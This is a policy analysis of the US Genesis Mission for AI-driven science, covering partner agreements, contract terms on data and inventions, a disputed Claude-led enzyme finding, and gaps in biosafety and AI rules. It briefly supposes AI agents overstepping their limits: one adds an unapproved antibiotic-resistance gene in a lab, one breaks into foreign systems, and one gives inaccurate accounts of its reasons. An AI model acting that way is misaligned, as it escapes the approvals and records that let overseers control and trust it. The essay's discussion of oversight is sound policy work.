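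President Trump rejected the idea of new rules in September and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Trump was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Other executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves.

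The Trump administration has nevertheless delayed individual models on security grounds. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such delays keep a model from customers, but its developer may still be able to use it for research, which is where the feedback takes place. They could slow that research indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Local opposition may already be slowing it too, as Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

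## Who controls the data, the models and the results?

The Genesis Mission runs partly on technology that the government doesn't own. The Energy Department has the national laboratories, their supercomputers and decades of measurements, but companies own the frontier models and much of the cloud computing. LawAI expected from the start that the mission would need private partners as well as Congress.

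### What have the companies agreed to?

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) named the Genesis Mission's first partners on 18 December 2025. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several chip and server makers. All 24 signed memorandums of understanding, which describe what the parties hope to do together and are usually not binding. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), the organizations had either answered a request for information or already had related projects with the department. Anything they produce for the mission is supposed to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one manufacturer's design.

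The memorandums commit the companies to little. BABL AI's *OpenAI, U.S. Department of Energy Expand AI Collaboration to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI's memorandum authorises no specific projects and leaves those to later agreements. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes Oracle's agreement as non-binding. Anthropic's agreement is a multi-year partnership in which the company supplies AI tools and helps researchers connect its models to their data and instruments.

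A consortium of about 70 members handles much of the practical work. It has working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, and the U.S. Department of Energy has put TechWerx, an outside intermediary, in charge of it. MeriTalk reports that the consortium also lines up partners, executes agreements and tracks projects. This is probably quicker than ordinary federal contracting, but it also lets companies help write the data standards that their own products will have to meet.

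Industry's promised $2.5 billion comes largely as computing, access to models and tokens, so the companies mostly retain ownership of what they provide. They may also gain future customers, because the free credits eventually run out and switching is inconvenient for a laboratory that has written its software around one company's model. OpenAI told FedScoop that it wanted more researchers at the national laboratories to use frontier models.

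The companies also learn from the people who use their products. A chemist who corrects an agent's plan supplies expert judgement that AI developers otherwise pay for. A memorandum that authorises no projects can't settle who may keep those corrections, so the later agreements matter more than the announcements.

### What the model contracts say

The Genesis order required the energy secretary to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments", but gave no deadline. The closest thing to those policies is a set of model contracts, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). The department posted them on 2 July, about three weeks before it chose the first projects. The contracts apply to the research teams the department funds, which can negotiate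 some of the terms, but not to the 24 memorandums.

| What a project produces | Who owns it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An invention by the funded team | The team, if it chooses to keep it | The government can use it free of charge, including to develop scientific AI models |
| An invention by a partner laboratory | Depends on the laboratory's own contract with the department | The team has an option to negotiate an exclusive licence for an agreed use |
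| New data and models | Whoever developed them, or both parties if they worked jointly | On proprietary terms, the owner can keep them confidential, for five years in the standard data agreement |
| An adapted version of an existing model | The developer, both parties, or a split between them | The licence on the original model still applies |

The terms in the second row are valuable to companies because a firm that leads a project gets a chance at exclusive rights to what a public laboratory invents. The patent terms also address Kratsios's complaint that other countries manufacture what Americans invent. Products based on a funded invention must be made substantially in the United States, and the government can take the patent from an owner who breaks this rule. The department can waive the rule if American manufacturing isn't commercially feasible. A battery company might have a good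 case for a waiver, since much of its supply chain is in Asia.

Under the standard data agreement, a team may use an outside AI service only if both parties have approved it and it has controls that stop the provider from keeping the data or training on it. On paper, a company that only supplies a model therefore gets little of the laboratories' data. A company that joins a project as a research partner gets more, because it can own what it develops.

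### Renting a model or building one

The case for partnership is strong in the short run. The companies already have the best general-purpose models, and a government starting its own would need years and a great deal of money to catch up. Congress has also shown little interest in paying. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request, which is about half of what the companies say their contributions are worth.

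A supplier can change its prices or withdraw a model. A government order can also interrupt access, as happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026. The model contracts can limit access in a less obvious way. If a university team adapts a company's model to predict how electrolytes behave, the team may own the adapted version. But the standard data agreement lets it use the original only during the project unless it has a separate licence, so it could be barred from running its own version afterwards.

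Withdrawing a model matters more for some results than for others. If a model suggests an electrolyte, anyone can still mix and test it after the model is withdrawn. A mathematical proof written in Lean can also be checked without the model that wrote it. But if a model sorted 100,000 X-ray patterns into known and unknown crystals, another group would need the same model to repeat the analysis exactly. The contracts require teams to keep logs and records of model versions, but these help only if someone can still run the recorded version. The department could ask suppliers to deposit retired models at a national laboratory, where approved scientists could use them to check old results.

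Universities without an award face a simpler problem, the price of computing for agents. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day in August 2026. If five people in a university group each used $600 worth a day for 230 working days, the group would pay $690,000 at customer prices, about as much as a small Genesis award.

Other governments own more of the system, though none is fully independent. Britain pays for public supercomputers and for OpenBind, whose data and drug-binding model anyone can use. For general-purpose tools, the UK government has promised only to "explore access-models", and it is also accepting credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU plans to reserve time for scientists at gigafactories that companies will also use. The Chinese Academy of Sciences builds its own model, Panshi, so its institutes don't have to rely on a commercial supplier, but there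 is little outside evidence of how good the model is. A government that owns its computers also still depends on whoever makes the chips.

Genesis is a mixture, since some of its money pays national laboratories to train scientific models. This division seems sensible, because a public laboratory with unique measurements can build a good model of materials, while a company is better placed to supply the general-purpose agent that uses it. The government would still need a second supplier for the agent, or an open model it could run on its own machines.

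### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

A supplier can also become a competitor. Anthropic, whose partnership with the Energy Department covers the life sciences, has opened its own biology laboratory. On 23 September 2026 the company announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar molecular system in bacteriophages.

The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Bacteria have similar repeats in CRISPR, the natural defence system that scientists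 turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named its find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it in the process. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

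Both accounts could be true. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports Mestre's statement that his group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. Claude could therefore have reached the same result without seeing his drafts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work, but outsiders can't rule it out because they can't inspect the training data. An independent auditor could search that data for Mestre's text, check whether Anthropic finished training the model before he uploaded it, and examine the agents' logs to see what they had read.

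Scientific credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic, although its report has not been peer reviewed. This convention assumes that the two groups worked separately. A scientist who shows a draft to a colleague expects the colleague not to use it, and if they do, others in the field may find out. Mestre has no comparable way to find out what happened to the drafts he gave Claude. He is now winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models, but he would also have to trust what those companies say about how they use his drafts.

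The discovery is also smaller than the publicity implied. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed as new only the pattern beside it and what that pattern suggests. Nobody has shown what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing". The search was still impressive, since Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for that kind of analysis.

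### Can an AI agent be an inventor?

Under US law, only a human can be an inventor. A federal appeals court decided this in 2022, in a case brought by a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the inventor on two patent applications. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software. A person who uses AI can patent the result if she meets the ordinary test of conception, which requires her to have a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

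A chemist easily meets this test if she designs an electrolyte and uses a model to predict its voltage. Her position is weaker if she only asks a closed-loop system for "a better electrolyte" and it works out the recipe, because a goal isn't an invention. She could argue that she conceived the invention when she recognised what the recipe was and why it worked, but it is uncertain whether courts would accept this. The safest course is to keep a record of the choices people made, such as which ingredients to allow and which results to pursue.

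This gives companies a reason to play down their scientists' role when they want publicity, even though they have to emphasise it when they want a patent. Anthropic said that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", a statement that might weaken a patent application.

The Genesis contracts may also leave a gap for inventions that no person conceived. They define an invention as something that is or may be patentable or otherwise legally protectable, and the team's duty to report it depends on a human inventor describing it in writing. If no person conceived the electrolyte, the rule about manufacturing in the United States may not apply to it. The department's simplified patent terms contain no special provision for this, although the order asked for a policy on AI-directed experiments. A company that can't get a patent may also keep the recipe secret, and other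 scientists would then not get the description that a patent makes public.

### Which data are closed, and to whom?

*Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls scientific datasets a "national strategic asset". The model contracts apply this idea unevenly, because they offer both open and proprietary terms. The department encourages teams on open terms to publish. One version of the agreement with a national laboratory commits both sides to release their data and the trained model under an open-source licence.

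Under the proprietary terms, a team needs the department's written approval to share unpublished data or inventions with organisations controlled by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus. For two years after the project ends, it also needs approval to share them with any other foreign-controlled organisations, including those in allied countries. Both rules exempt open licences to the general public. A team could therefore publish a dataset for everyone, including chemists in Beijing, but would need permission to send an unpublished copy to a company in Oxford.

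The exception makes some sense as a way to stop a foreign company from gaining a private advantage at American taxpayers' expense, but less as protection against dangerous knowledge, so the contracts handle that risk separately. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or a chemical weapon, the parties must test it for misuse, and they may then restrict or withhold it. The work is meant to be unclassified, but the department can review it for classification at any time.

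Some restrictions also apply inside American laboratories. The contracts count anyone who isn't a US citizen as a foreign national, who may need government approval to use export-controlled data or models. Many new PhDs in computer science and mathematics are on temporary visas, so some of the people best able to improve a model might not be allowed to use it.

Temporary secrecy can be fair in exchange for private investment, because a company that paid for half of a dataset will want some return before its rivals see it. But five years is a long time in AI. Measurements from early 2027 could stay confidential until 2032, and the Genesis Mission is supposed to double the productivity of American research by 2036. AlphaFold depended on an open archive that its developer, a London company, could use without asking permission.

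## What rules apply to government-backed automated research, and what do they miss?

Laws on biosafety, exports and data already apply to automated research because they cover the work regardless of who or what chooses it. Very few rules deal with what an AI agent does between experiments.

A biology project shows where the gaps in the rules are. The US Department of Energy is building the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), a network of robots and data at four national laboratories. According to PNNL, the national laboratory in Washington State that helps lead the project, scientists there will use a new automated system to study microbes that live without oxygen. Industry uses such microbes to make chemicals, fuels and materials.

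Suppose a team on a similar network asks an AI agent to design a bacterium that makes more of a raw material for plastic. The agent uses a language model and a genome model, runs calculations on a shared supercomputer and orders DNA. Robots alter and grow the bacteria, and the agent uses the results to choose the next changes. The team then publishes its findings. Rules could apply to the models, the computing platform, the laboratory, the materials or the publication.

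### The model

In the United States, federal controls on models are mostly voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards caution. But the government kept its framework for reviewing the models confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity, and without seeing the framework, biologists cannot tell how closely the reviewers look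 at biology.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on paper. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
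3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The Genesis order contains no such commitment about how agents behave. However, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and it covers only the companies' own models. Universities that train genome models and national laboratories that connect a company's model to a robot have made no commitment under it.

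On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to hold the first board review by that January date. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards they are meant to check are in place.

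Each company also picks its own auditor, since the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from a requirement to use accredited auditors, but her question is fair, because an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

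Voluntary promises can have some legal effect. In *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that such commitments could come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court might ask why the developer had no outside auditor. Some requirements are already binding under state law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

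The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also exempts research on AI products before they reach the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

The word "sole" makes the first exemption narrower than it sounds. In the bacterium project, the exemption would cover a genome model that a university built only for research, and probably the team's own robot-control software. It would not cover the language model, because its maker also sells it to programmers and lawyers. Makers of general-purpose models like this one must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any that took more than 10²⁵ calculations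 to train, must also test for large-scale risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to fine makers that break these rules since August 2026.

EU law therefore applies to the project mainly through a supplier. The genome model is the part of the project best able to design a new organism, but it might not be subject to these duties even without the research exemption. The Commission's guidelines describe models that can generate text, speech, images or video, so one that produces only DNA sequences normally would not be covered.

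Abolishing the research exemption would also add few duties for most laboratory agents. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and to the safety parts of certain products. Choosing experiments is not a listed use.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with their developers' agreement. China's 2023 rules cover generative AI that companies offer to the public, but exempt research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. European and Chinese AI rules both exempt some research, though they differ in most other respects.

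### The computing platform

The Genesis order is much stricter about the platform than about what happens on it. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, must run the platform under the rules on classified information, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity. Outside partners face "uniform and stringent" controls on data, including export controls, and "the highest standards of vetting". Officials would therefore check the bacterium project's team before it could use the supercomputer.

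The White House order does not contain the word "safety". It lists biotechnology as a priority field but sets no separate duty on biological safety, and it has no rule on how agents should behave. The closest provision required Wright to review what robotic laboratories could do and the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. He had to identify missing standards, but not write or adopt any. "Operational standards" could mean emergency stops and limits on an agent's authority, or merely a common format for instructions.

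The order also does not require Wright's annual report to cover safety, so if an agent ruined a reactor, the order would not require anyone to report it.

There is a reasonable case for these omissions, because the order must operate within existing law and laboratories must follow biosafety rules whether or not it repeats them. But when the order came out, the government was still rewriting several of those rules. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, saw the mission as a chance to finish that work. The administration has since issued policies on DNA screening and on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but these control materials and kinds of research, and largely don't cover what AI agents do.

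The Department of Energy has added to the logs and misuse tests in its model contracts. In October 2026, it published Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools. A researcher can ask a coding assistant whether her software is safe, and the assistant will review it using the department's instructions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). The package also covers how to evaluate and monitor agents, and outsiders can suggest improvements.

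This is practical, and researchers may use it more readily than a long manual. But it is guidance, so a team can ignore it. Reviewing the code also would not reveal whether the agent's next bacterium is safe to grow. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that NIST, the federal standards body, intends to join the Genesis consortium. NIST would be an obvious choice to write the missing operational standards, although it already has to verify the country's DNA screening software.

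### The laboratory

Biosafety rules predate AI agents and are in some ways stronger than the rules written for them. A US regulation on worker safety requires the contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories to have a biosafety committee review work with biological agents that can cause disease. Institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health need a similar committee for genetic engineering. In the EU and Britain, a laboratory must assess the risk and notify the authorities before it genetically modifies microbes, and it needs their consent for the riskier classes of work. China requires registration or approval, depending on the laboratory's biosafety level.

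All these systems depend on a person being able to describe the work in advance, but an agent in a closed loop may change the plan every few days. Suppose the committee has approved changes to 12 genes that affect how much of the chemical the bacterium makes. After the third round, the agent adds a gene for antibiotic resistance, so that an antibiotic will kill the unmodified bacteria and leave only the altered ones. Biologists use this method routinely, but some combinations of microbe and drug need special approval because the resistance could make an infection harder to treat.

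The same rule applies whether a chemist or an agent chose the gene, but someone has to notice the change. If the robots finish a round every two days and the committee meets once a month, the agent will complete about 15 rounds between meetings. The committee would do better to approve limits in advance, as the Toronto researcher did, and have software block anything outside them. Current biosafety rules allow a committee to require this, but they were not written for such a system.

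In its November 2025 strategy, the UK government said it would work with teams automating the whole research workflow on a framework for safe deployment. The work would consider biological security and involve ARIA, a public agency that funds research with a high risk of failure. ARIA has since funded a first group of "AI scientist" projects. The government set no deadline for the framework, and it is unclear how far officials have got. Britain is therefore paying for the systems before it has settled how scientists should deploy them. Funding the projects first could show which failures occur in practice, but only if the teams have to report them.

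China relies more on ethics review. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, an institution must set up an ethics committee if its research in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches sensitive questions. The committee reviews studies that involve people, animals or possible harm to health, the environment or public order. Outside experts then review the riskiest work a second time. The official list of such work includes creating new species with a major effect on health or the environment, and developing highly autonomous decision systems for situations that could endanger people.

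The Chinese list is unusually relevant because its second item might cover an agent that runs a hazardous laboratory. But the item applies to developing such a system, not using one. A team that used a finished agent to improve a harmless bacterium might need only an ordinary review, or none. The committee also usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the research, which is a weakness of American biosafety committees too.

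### Materials and publication

The agent needs materials to make its bacterium, and the rules on DNA orders apply at this stage. Those rules have the gaps described earlier, in private research and between countries. China's biosecurity law also requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents.

The bacterium already exists by the time the research is published. Export-control laws in all four places can restrict dangerous technical knowledge, but Western laws mostly exempt basic research and public information. Funders and journals therefore make many of the decisions. Guidelines from China's science ministry rule out listing generative AI as an author, which keeps a person responsible for the paper but does not address dangerous results.

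| Point of control | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Voluntary accord and early access; California's reporting law | Duties on general-purpose models; exemption for research-only systems | Voluntary government tests | Rules for public services; exemption for research institutions |
| Computing platform | Genesis vetting, cybersecurity and export controls | Access terms and data-protection law | Access terms and data-protection law | Cybersecurity and data-security laws |
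| Laboratory | Biosafety committees; registration for the most dangerous pathogens | Risk assessment and notice to authorities | Risk assessment and notice to authorities | Registration or approval by biosafety level; ethics review |
| Materials | DNA screening for federally funded scientists | Compulsory DNA screening proposed | Voluntary DNA screening guidance | Registration of listed equipment and agents |
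| Publication | Genesis contract terms; export controls | Grant terms; export controls | Funders' terms; export controls | Authorship guidance; export controls |

No one listed in this table is clearly responsible for the connection between the model and the robots. The developer tests the model without the robots, and the biosafety committee reviews the bacterium, often without examining the AI agent.

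### What new rules would cost

Li Guojie, who warned of irreversible dependence on AI, wants a separate risk category for AI for science, with human decision rights and a way to resume work without AI. Under this proposal, a scientist in the bacterium project would approve each kind of genetic change, a named institution would answer for accidents, and the laboratory would keep staff who could continue without the agent. The main cost would be paying those staff.

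His category may also be too broad. AI for science includes both a program that predicts a protein's shape on a laptop and an agent that controls a reactor, and these pose very different risks. Rules would probably work better if they were based on what a system can physically do rather than the subject it works on. His proposal is also not official policy. HK01 reports that Chinese leaders recently included AI for science in a central document on technology-led growth for the first time, and the passage it quotes is about making research more efficient.

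Approval by risk level would follow the physical danger more closely. Work with well-understood, harmless microbes could start at once, while work that might give a microbe a dangerous new ability would wait for expert review. A six-week review would take up about 15 per cent of a nine-month Genesis award, a serious delay for a small project. A project's risk level may also change after approval, as it did when the agent chose the resistance gene. The system therefore works only if the limits on the agent's work are set correctly and the agent has to stop when it reaches them.

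Incident reporting would show where those limits fail. A single laboratory learns little from its own good record. If it completes 1,000 runs without an accident, the true rate *p* could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a laboratory with that accident rate would have a clean record about one time in 20. If 100 similar laboratories pooled their reports and none had an accident in 100,000 runs, the limit would fall to about 3 in 100,000. Reports of near misses would be more useful still, since they are more common than accidents.

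Reporting near misses takes staff time, but the harder problem is that it can damage a laboratory's reputation. A laboratory that reports ten near misses looks more dangerous than a rival that reports none, and both may be applying for the same grant. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by having NASA, which does not punish pilots, collect confidential reports for the aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for laboratories would need a body that does not also fund research.

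Logs make such reports far easier to investigate. The Genesis contracts already require logs, so the extra cost would come from storing more detail and protecting trade secrets. A log doesn't prevent problems by itself, though, and someone has to read it. It should record the agent's actions and the instruments' measurements rather than rely on the agent's account of its reasons, which may be wrong.

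Outside evaluation would bring in people who did not build the system. Few specialists understand AI agents, robots and microbiology well enough to evaluate these systems, so the work would be slow and expensive. An evaluator might also approve a model that becomes dangerous once a laboratory gives it new tools. Testing the complete set-up would be more useful for automated science, but evaluators would have to test each laboratory separately and repeat the test after important changes.

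Governments could impose any of these measures as grant conditions without a new law. The American screening policy already works this way. Two weeks of extra paperwork would take about 5 per cent of one researcher's time on a nine-month project, which would be easier to accept if the new forms replaced existing ones.

Grant conditions don't reach privately funded laboratories. Sokhansanj and Arnold raise the mixed case of a company that takes a model or data from the federal platform and runs the experiments in its own laboratory. An agency could attach terms to the use of its model, but a company that built its own similar system might be entirely outside federal oversight. A later administration could also drop the conditions as easily as this one added them. Grant conditions are still a good place to start, because governments are paying for many of the first large automated laboratories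 and can learn from them before writing a law for everyone else.

### Cooperation between rivals

The United States and China have agreed to discuss some of these risks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The governments' statements match closely, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

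The next exchange was due in November, around a summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two governments can therefore share information about testing more easily than they can agree on limits to what they build.

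The announced wording leaves open what counts as an incident. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer would probably count. An altered microbe that escapes from an automated laboratory might instead be a matter for health officials, who have a separate duty to notify the World Health Organization of possible international emergencies. The two governments could agree in advance on what counts and who would make the call.

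Allies have concentrated more on sharing research than on safety. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025. Its aims include developing scientific datasets, and it provides for cooperation between the two governments' AI testing institutes. But the deal is a non-binding memorandum, and American officials suspended work on it that December during a wider trade dispute. Axios describes the Energy Department's $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, agreed in June 2026, as the international expansion of Genesis. Such partnerships could spread common safety standards along with common data formats, but the standards would have to be written first.

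Biosafety is probably the easiest subject for rivals to agree on, because an infection that escapes from a laboratory can cross any border. The United States, China, Britain and every EU country belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his government would pioneer an AI system to help verify compliance. Verification is difficult because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment, and a country may not want foreigners to see either.

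Chinese and American laboratories could exchange accident reports without sharing the strain or the data. They could tell each other, for example, that an agent had changed an approved genetic design or that a robot had failed to seal a container. Some governments would still be reluctant to share them, since even a short report shows what a laboratory is working on. They could begin by reporting accidents involving harmless microbes, where there is little to hide and the robots fail in many of the same ways.
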